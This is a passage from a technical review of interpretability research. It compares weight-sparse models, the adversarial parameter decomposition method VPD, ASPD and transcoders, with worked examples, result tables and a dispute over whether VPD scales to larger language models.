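The order of the four models stayed the same when three other language models wrote the rules and when different passing scores were used. The rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, so the order is much better established than any single percentage.

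Whether a weight passes also depends on the size of its effect. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001 pass the strict test. Dense models have very few weights with effects this large, and dividing by a tiny $\Delta\text{CE}$ makes the score noisy. This probably explains some of the dense models' failures, but not all, because the sparse models also do better among weights with effects of similar size.

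Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but they reach this majority by counting the zero weights as explained. If 99% of the weights in the OpenAI model are zero and 15% of the rest pass, the weights that pass are 0.15% of the total.

### What a rule leaves out

Rules for single weights can give more detail than a description of the whole neuron. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Separate rules link some of these weights to numbers with one, two or three digits. A neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". Some of its weights raise its activation for such verbs, while others lower it for "thought" and "believed", which the model might otherwise confuse with them. But 66 of the neuron's 86 input weights had effects too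 small to measure reliably.

A rule predicts when a weight matters, but not what the weight computes. We can know that a weight matters at "import" and "from" without knowing whether it raises or lowers a neuron's activation, or what that neuron does to the output. In this respect the test is less demanding than the explanation of the string-closing circuit, which follows a signal to the prediction. But it is more demanding than the intruder test, because it measures the effect of removing the weight.

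The Python rules usually use only one or two tokens, so the method can miss weights that depend on meaning or on distant context. One weight helps the OpenAI model avoid closing a string too early. For that weight, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could also use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. Some weights that failed may therefore have simple explanations that the rules could not express.

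All four models are small, and the new passages came from the same kind of text as the original ones. The results do not show whether larger sparse models would have similar rates or whether the rules would hold on unusual inputs.

### Why single entries of a dense matrix can fail

The low rates for dense models do not show that their matrices have no readable parts. Suppose a matrix contains two mechanisms. The first is active only on text about sport, where the input is $(1,1)$, and the second only on computer code, where the input is $(1,-1)$:

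$$W = \tfrac32\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each mechanism has a simple description. The first produces the entire output on sport, $(3,3)$, and the second produces the entire output on code, $(1,-1)$.

Setting the top-left entry to zero changes the output on sport to $(1,3)$ and the output on code to $(-1,-1)$, so the first number falls by 2 in both cases. If the two kinds of text are equally common and the loss grows with the squared error, the rule "the text is about sport" has a recovery of 0.5 and an inverse of 0.5, so its score is 0.5 and it fails. The same happens with the other three entries, because every entry is part of both mechanisms.

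Removing the whole first mechanism instead reduces the output on sport to zero and leaves the output on code at $(1,-1)$, so the same rule gives a score of 1. Both components pass the test that all four entries fail.

Rotating the input and output coordinates by 45° turns this matrix into

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

in which each nonzero entry is one mechanism. Weight-sparse training encourages a model to arrange its computation in this way from the start. A dense model has no such incentive, so its mechanisms may be spread over many entries.

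Larger units in dense models sometimes work better than single weights. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. A neuron combines a row of input weights, so it can have a clear role even if none of those weights does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their test to better units in dense models, such as the components that parameter decomposition learns. They have tested only single weights so far, so their results don't show whether such components would pass.

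## Decomposing the weights of language models, 2026

A dense matrix can contain readable components even if its individual weights are not readable. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for such components in a whole language model. Their earlier method, SPD, had worked mainly on toy networks. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's rank-one components and causal importances. It also keeps SPD's central rule that removing or shrinking any combination of unimportant components should leave the output unchanged. Its main additions are an adversary that searches for combinations that break this rule and a penalty on components that are needed too often.

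### An adversary that chooses the masks

SPD's rule already excludes a lookup table, meaning a decomposition with one memorised answer per input. Suppose a layer copies the plane in which the seven weekdays lie on a circle, so that its matrix acts there as the identity $I$. A decomposition could give each day its own component $w_iw_i^\top$, where $w_i$ is the unit vector in that day's direction. Each day's component alone reproduces that day exactly, so each input needs only one component. But the seven components add up to $\tfrac72 I$ rather than $I$, so something else has to supply $-\tfrac52 I$. VPD keeps any such difference in a leftover matrix, which counts as unimportant on every input.

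This lookup table breaks the rule. If the masks keep all seven components and remove the leftover matrix, the output for Monday is 3.5 times its correct size.

The random masks in SPD would also expose this table, because they would typically produce an error of about 85% of the correct output. They are worse at exposing faults that mostly cancel. Suppose 100 components count as unimportant on some input, but 50 of them would each raise a logit by 0.1 and the other 50 would each lower it by 0.1. Random masks typically change the logit by only about 0.3, but an adversary that keeps the first 50 and removes the rest changes it by 5.

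Training never brings the error all the way to zero, so a good average can hide such cases. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, they could afterwards find masks that made the predictions worse than random. VPD therefore uses both kinds of mask. Where SPD draws the number $r_c$ in each component's mask at random, the adversary adjusts all these numbers by gradient ascent to maximise

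$$D\bigl(f(x\,|\,W)\,\|\,f(x\,|\,W'(r))\bigr),$$

the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model.

An adversary with no limits would be too strict. In the example with 100 components, suppose the direction of each effect varies from one input to the next. The effects are then ordinary interference, and the model works despite them. A mask tailored to one input still changes the logit by 5 on that input, but typically changes it by only about 0.7 on another. If the directions are the same on every input, the mask does damage on all of them, and the decomposition is at fault.

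Bushnaq and colleagues want the adversary to find only systematic faults. During training, it keeps its choices from one batch of text to the next and adjusts them three times per batch. During evaluation, it starts fresh but must use the same choices for every text in the batch.

### A penalty on frequent use

Needing few components per token does not guarantee that each one does a single job. If one mechanism reads direction $a$, another reads $b$ and both write $u$, their sum still has rank one:

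$$ua^\top + ub^\top = u(a+b)^\top.$$

When the model never needs two components at the same token, merging them does not increase the importance penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such mergers in some components, which seemed to do one job when their reading was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative.

They therefore added a second penalty. If $s_c$ is the number of tokens in a batch at which component $c$ is important, it is roughly

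$$\sum_c s_c\,\log_2(1+s_c).$$

A component that is important at 1,000 tokens contributes 9,967 to the penalty. Two components that are each important at 500 tokens contribute 8,969 in total, so splitting the merged component lowers the penalty by 10%. The ordinary importance penalty is 1,000 either way.

The logarithm can be justified by information theory. An error in a component's stored numbers does damage every time the model uses that component, so frequently used components need more precision, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of use. But Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the formula largely by trial and error, and are not confident that it is the best choice. If the penalty is too weak, VPD tends to find fewer components, each with several unrelated roles, so how finely it divides the weights depends partly on a setting the researchers choose.

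### A language model in 9,972 pieces

They decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a collection of varied text. They split all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers but left out the token embeddings, which hold more than half of the parameters. VPD had 38,912 components available, and 9,972 of them stayed in use. An average token position needs 205 components, which is about 2% of those in use, or between eight and nine per matrix.

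How much of the model's performance survives depends on which components remain:

| Components kept | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

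The last column shows how far through its training the original model had the same loss. With only the important components, the model performs as it did after about 11,800 of its 100,000 training steps. Its loss is 0.23 nats higher than the full model's, which means that the correct token typically gets about 20% less probability. Loss falls slowly late in training, so even a small rise is equivalent to losing many steps of training.

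Bushnaq and colleagues found only one other published figure to compare with VPD's 8% to 27%. An SAE with 16 million features recovered 10% when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. VPD's figures cover every layer, but of a far smaller model, and the comparison assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well.

The table also shows that the unimportant components still have some effect, since keeping random fractions of them gives a lower loss than removing them all. VPD trains with such fractions rather than complete removal, which may explain part of the difference.

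The adversary does more damage. With 20 steps of optimisation, its masks raise the KL divergence from the original predictions to 0.83 nats. The divergence reaches 3.8 with 80 steps, 25 with 160 and 40 with 320. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,277 tokens would diverge by at most 10.8. With 160 steps, the masked model is therefore confidently wrong, even though the masks affect only components that VPD classifies as unimportant, or the unimportant part of the others.

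Robustness to ablation matters for combining explanations. If one set of components explains the model on one input and another set explains it on a second input, the two sets together should still work on both. Otherwise, researchers could not build an account of the whole network from explanations of single predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness this requires or whether their decomposition has enough. They suggest that it only needs to withstand the ablations researchers are likely to perform, and they expect that better adversaries would produce more robust components.

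Another drawback is the size of the network that predicts causal importance. It is a transformer that reads all the activations entering the 24 matrices, at every position in the text. Based on the sizes given in the paper, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to describe. The rule for when each component matters is therefore complex, although the components are simple. Training the components took about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of the number used to train the original model.

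### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained two kinds of transcoder on the same model. In one, each feature writes to the output of its own MLP layer, and in the other, a feature can also write to later layers. They then replaced all four MLP layers at once and compared the rise in loss at different levels of sparsity.

Counting active parts fairly is difficult because VPD uses components from two matrices to reproduce one MLP layer, while a feature that writes to several layers has several decoder vectors. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD had the lower loss at the same sparsity, whether active parts were counted per matrix, per MLP output or by the number of parameters involved.

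A transcoder usually learns to reproduce the output of an MLP layer, while VPD learns to reproduce the model's final predictions, which the comparison measures. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD no longer outperformed them in every case. Those transcoders did best under the conditions they had trained for, such as receiving the original model's activations rather than activations containing errors from earlier replacements. VPD's remaining advantage was that its performance depended less on these conditions.

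The ranking was different on the intruder test, where VPD's components scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer and better than transcoders trained on the final predictions. In these comparisons, the first kind of transcoder matched VPD's readability and the second came close to its balance of sparsity and loss, but neither did both. VPD's scores were much lower when importances below 0.1 were included. Bushnaq and colleagues justify leaving these out on the grounds that doing so raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

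They also tested for feature splitting by giving VPD between half and four times the original number of components. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count includes only components active at least once per million tokens, a different criterion from the one used for the figure of 9,972.) Sparsity and reconstruction also hardly changed, so the extra components had gone unused. In contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

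The weekday example explains this result. A transcoder can add a feature for each new point on the circle, and its training does not constrain what the unused features add up to. In VPD, seven overlapping components would fail whenever the masks left several of them on, but two perpendicular components can reproduce the same plane without this problem.

The count stayed flat as capacity varied, which is good evidence that VPD does not split components merely because it has spare capacity. This doesn't establish that about 7,000 is the true number of mechanisms, because the experiment varied only the capacity. Changing the frequency penalty would probably change the count.

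### One attention behavior across several heads

Transcoders describe MLP layers. VPD also applies to attention matrices, where it revealed something that a list of sparse features would probably miss.

Many language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. In this model, one head in the second attention layer puts about 60% of its attention there, but other heads in that layer also attend to recent tokens. VPD's components can cut across heads because it decomposes the query matrix for the whole layer at once, and likewise the key matrix. In lightly adapted notation, the attention score in head $h$ from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ is then

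$$\text{score}^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,k}(v_c\cdot x_i)\,\bigl(u_c^{h\top}R_{i-j}\,u_k^h\bigr)\,(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

Here $c$ runs over the query components and $k$ over the key components. Each component reads along $v$, and $u^h$ is the part of its writing direction that belongs to head $h$. The model encodes position with the matrix $R_{i-j}$, a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The middle factor is therefore a fixed number for each combination of component pair, head and distance. This layer has 15 query components and 48 key components in use, so there are only 720 pairs to examine.

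In the pair that stood out, the query component is important at 96.7% of positions and the key component at 99.8%. In several heads, their middle factor is large for recent tokens and weak or negative for earlier ones. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed query components one at a time. Removing this one sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any of the others made no visible difference.

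It is less clear why the model uses several heads for this. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions the heads copy information from and found that they mostly differ, so the heads may be carrying different information about the recent past. But the differences from random matrices were small, and they call this evidence weak.

A component that is active at nearly every token can't be described by the inputs that activate it, and the intruder test couldn't help us interpret it. We can understand its role only by looking at how it combines with another component at each distance. Sparse dictionaries discourage units that are always on, so they tend to leave this kind of structure out.

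The same always-active query component also pairs with another key component, which is important at 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, and different heads cover different distances.

A more selective query component shows why causal importance has to depend on other tokens. It activates strongly on most forms of "is", "seems" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here", because only those words activate the key components that match it. In "he is", it activates strongly but has little to match. The mechanism is also crude, and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

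### How many components one prediction needs

Bushnaq and colleagues traced a few predictions through the model, including the closing bracket in `< u , v >`, which the model gives a probability of 0.547 after "v". They searched twice for the components behind this prediction, once by keeping the important components and removing everything else, and once with an adversary that could switch the other components back on.

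When the search didn't include an adversary, 14 components were enough for the prediction. But the prediction from these 14 failed completely when an adversary chose which of the other components to restore. Searching with an adversary gave a much larger circuit, which contained 162 components for a similar prediction two tokens earlier, after "u".

The larger circuit includes components that write the output of the second attention layer. Removing these components from the original model lowers the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015, so they matter. In the circuit itself, removing them lowers the probability to 0.021 under adversarial masks but leaves it at about 1 under the simpler masks. A researcher who used only the simpler masks would conclude that this attention layer is irrelevant.

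Drori found the same kind of error in weight-sparse transformers, where pruning produced small circuits that did a task differently from the full model. The bracket example suggests that an adversary can correct this error, but that the resulting circuit is much harder to read.

Even the larger circuit consists of rank-one components, each confined to one matrix, and a mechanism may need several of them. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote a procedure that merges components when this shortens the overall description, so it tends to group components that are often important together. The procedure compares importances only at the same token position, so it can miss a query and a key that work together across two positions, as in an induction head. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the merged groups, because they could interpret most components individually.

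### Editing emoticons by hand

A more practical test is to change a model by editing a component. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Most colons do not begin emoticons, so they could not just change what follows a colon, but the output matrix of the third MLP layer contains six components that respond specifically to the first character of an emoticon.

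They chose one, with reading direction $v$ and writing direction $u$, and replaced $u$ with a direction that raises the logit of "o":

$$W' = W - \Bigl(u + \alpha\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\Bigr)v^\top$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction for "o" in the matrix that produces the logits, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is correct because this component's reading is negative on emoticons.

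The manual edit worked, but ordinary training on 947 examples worked better, both on the text around emoticons and on text in general. The training fitted a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix, to predict "o" in the same places and change little else. An adapter trained on only 10 examples also beat the edit on the text around emoticons but did more damage elsewhere.

The adapters' training examples were also chosen using the component, from places where it was important. The success rate was the average probability of "o" where the component was active, so the experiment does not show what share of all emoticons the edit changes. It does suggest that such components could be used to find training examples when nobody has labelled any. Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately chose an easy case, in which a few components handled one behavior and almost nothing else.

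### Components tied to activation features

VPD evaluates a component by its effect on the model's final output, so the training signal must pass through every later layer. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that this is why VPD does not scale. Their alternative, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), learns from the output of the weight matrix itself and ties each component to a feature of the activations.

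For a matrix with input $x$ and output $y$, ASPD approximates the output as

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c(r)\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c.$$

The gate $g_c$ is 1 when feature $c$ is active in the residual stream $r$ and 0 otherwise. The features come from a sparse encoder, which is trained at the same time to reconstruct $r$, as an SAE is. The total loss combines the errors in $y$ and $r$. About 32 components are active at each token.

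Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder trained on the same matrix. They used one matrix from each of three models: an MLP matrix from GPT-2 small, an MLP matrix from Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix from Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. For the intruder test, Llama 3.3 70B judged 200 components per method:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
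|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 53% | 22% | 26% |
| VPD with a local loss, importance above 0.1 | 41% | 38% | 34% |

Chance is 20%, so plain VPD fails on both larger models, even with the cut-off that Bushnaq and colleagues recommend. Its components on Gemma also fired on many of the same tokens, with an average overlap of 44%, compared with 3% for ASPD. Adding ASPD's local loss to VPD raised the scores to 38% and 34%. Cao and colleagues still describe the result as uninterpretable, although both scores are clearly above chance.

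An ASPD component fires exactly when its activation feature does, so the intruder test measures how interpretable the feature is. The score would be the same if the component's reading and writing directions were meaningless.

Cao and colleagues tested the writing directions separately, using an SAE trained independently on the matrix's output. For each component, they found the SAE feature it affected most, and a language model rated their similarity in meaning from 1 to 3. On Qwen, ASPD's pairs scored 0.61 points above random pairs, the transcoder's 0.64 and VPD's 0.17. On Gemma, the differences were 0.30, 0.27 and −0.02 respectively. ASPD's writing directions therefore carry some meaning, but only about as much as those of an ordinary transcoder.

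### What the weight edits measure

In another test, Cao and colleagues chose a feature of the independent SAE, found the components that affected it most and subtracted them from the weight matrix. They measured the chosen feature's share of the total change in all SAE features, then divided it by the share when they subtracted an equal number of random components instead.

On Qwen, the ratio was 6.7 for ASPD, 2.5 for the transcoder and 0.9 for VPD. Targeting several features at once gave ratios of 11.1, 2.0 and 0.8 respectively. On Gemma, the transcoder did better than ASPD, with 4.3 against 2.7 for single features.

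In the single-feature edits on Qwen, 5.3% of the change fell on the target with ASPD and 5.0% with the transcoder, so the targeted edits were about equally precise. The ratios differ mainly because random ASPD components were less precise than random transcoder features. The edits do favour their targets, since one feature among tens of thousands would get far less than 5% of the change by chance, but with either method about 95% of the change fell on other features.

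Cao and colleagues also measured these changes only at tokens where the target features were active, so the score leaves out any damage an edit does at tokens where the component should be off. This is a particular concern for ASPD because, unlike VPD, it doesn't require the components to add up to the original weights or the output to be preserved when unimportant components are removed.

A decomposition can have zero local loss even if its components don't add up to the model's weights. Suppose a layer multiplies a number by 3 on all text. One component could be 3 with a gate that opens for sport, and another could be 3 with a gate that opens for computer code. When its gate is open, each component reproduces the output exactly, so the local loss is zero. But the two add up to 6. Subtracting the sport component from the real weight leaves 0, which destroys the output on code as well, because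 the gates exist only in the decomposition.

Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements because enforcing them lowered the transcoder's intruder score on Qwen. When they made its components add up to the matrix, the score fell from 60% to 36%. When they made its output survive random removals, the score fell to 22%, close to chance. They concluded that the requirements do more harm than good, but still think robustness to removal could be valuable and leave it for future work.

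The same result could also mean that the readable components were never parts of the matrix, since components stop being readable once they have to be. Or the requirements may only make training harder, since the researchers had to adapt losses designed for a different method. Checking the edits on tokens where the gates are closed would help decide between these explanations. If the readable components are real parts of the weights, subtracting them should leave those tokens almost unchanged.

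### Whether a transcoder is already a parameter decomposition

Cao and colleagues point out that a transcoder for a single matrix fits their formula. Take the encoder vector as the reading direction $v_c$, the decoder vector as the writing direction $u_c$, and open the gate when the reading is positive. Leaving out biases, each term is then

$$\mathbf{1}[v_c\cdot x>0]\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c = \text{ReLU}(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c,$$

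which is what a transcoder computes. They conclude that a transcoder is a parameter decomposition, and that ASPD generalises it by letting the gate and the reading use different directions.

The algebra is correct, but a transcoder's rank-one matrices $u_cv_c^\top$ do not have to add up to $W$. They only have to give the right output when the right gates are open. The transcoder therefore provides a set of sparse features and the directions through which a replacement layer reads and writes them, which is not a decomposition of the parameters under the definition that Bushnaq and colleagues use.

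ASPD's components are thus mostly the same kind of feature that an SAE finds, described in terms of the weights. ASPD adds an estimate of what the matrix reads and writes when each feature is present. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and used these estimates to follow information through the model. In one MLP layer, a component that fires on the names of broadcasters such as NBC and Fox feeds another that fires on news in general.

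They also examined how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads responsible. Within those heads, ASPD found components for detecting repeated names, for induction and for suppressing attention to the repeated name. Subtracting one query component and one key component from the weights of the head that suppresses attention removed much of the expected attention pattern. Because this edit changed the original model, its effect is better evidence than the intruder scores that the components correspond to something in the weights. But the researchers already knew which heads to examine and what those heads did, and several of the components are still only partly understood.

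VPD provides stronger evidence of structure beyond sparse features, because its components have to account for the model's actual weight matrices. The best example of such structure is the query component that is always active. But the evidence comes from a four-layer model, and an adversary can still break the decomposition.

### The dispute over scaling

Bushnaq and colleagues describe their four-layer network as a "non-toy" model. Cao and colleagues call it a toy and say that VPD is uninterpretable on anything larger. The main evidence for this is their baselines, which differ from the original experiment in ways that could matter.

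Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices of their model together, over about 13 billion tokens. Cao and colleagues trained VPD on one matrix per model, over 2 billion tokens. For plain VPD, they used the same sparsity penalty strength on all three models. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this setting is among the most sensitive and often needs tuning, since a penalty that is too strong ruins the reconstruction and one that is too weak leaves too many components active.

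Cao and colleagues found that VPD's penalty was often too weak or too strong, and built a version that adjusts it automatically during training. This version scored no better, at 20% on Qwen, so poor sparsity alone probably does not explain VPD's failure.

Decomposing a single matrix may be a bigger handicap for VPD. A large model can often compensate for changes to one of its matrices. When it does, few of that matrix's components have much effect on the final output, so VPD would have little training signal. ASPD avoids this problem because it is trained to reproduce the matrix's output whether or not later layers use it. This makes training easier, but it also means that ASPD may describe computations that don't affect the model's predictions.

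On GPT-2, VPD scored 53% with the recommended cut-off, about the same as the transcoder, which suggests that the baseline was not simply broken. The failure on Gemma and Qwen could come from the size of the models, the choice of matrix or too little training. Running ASPD on the four-layer model, for which Bushnaq and colleagues have released their decomposition, would at least compare the methods where both work. Decomposing every matrix of a larger model with VPD would test directly whether the method scales, but it would take a lot of compute if the importance network has to remain several times larger than the model.

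Sparse Weight Decomposition, which Yan, Huang and colleagues published in August 2026, has a narrower aim. Cao and colleagues describe it as a way to find sparse representations of the parameters, from which researchers can extract circuits. They consider it, like earlier work on singular directions, limited in interpretability, but they did not include it in their experiments.
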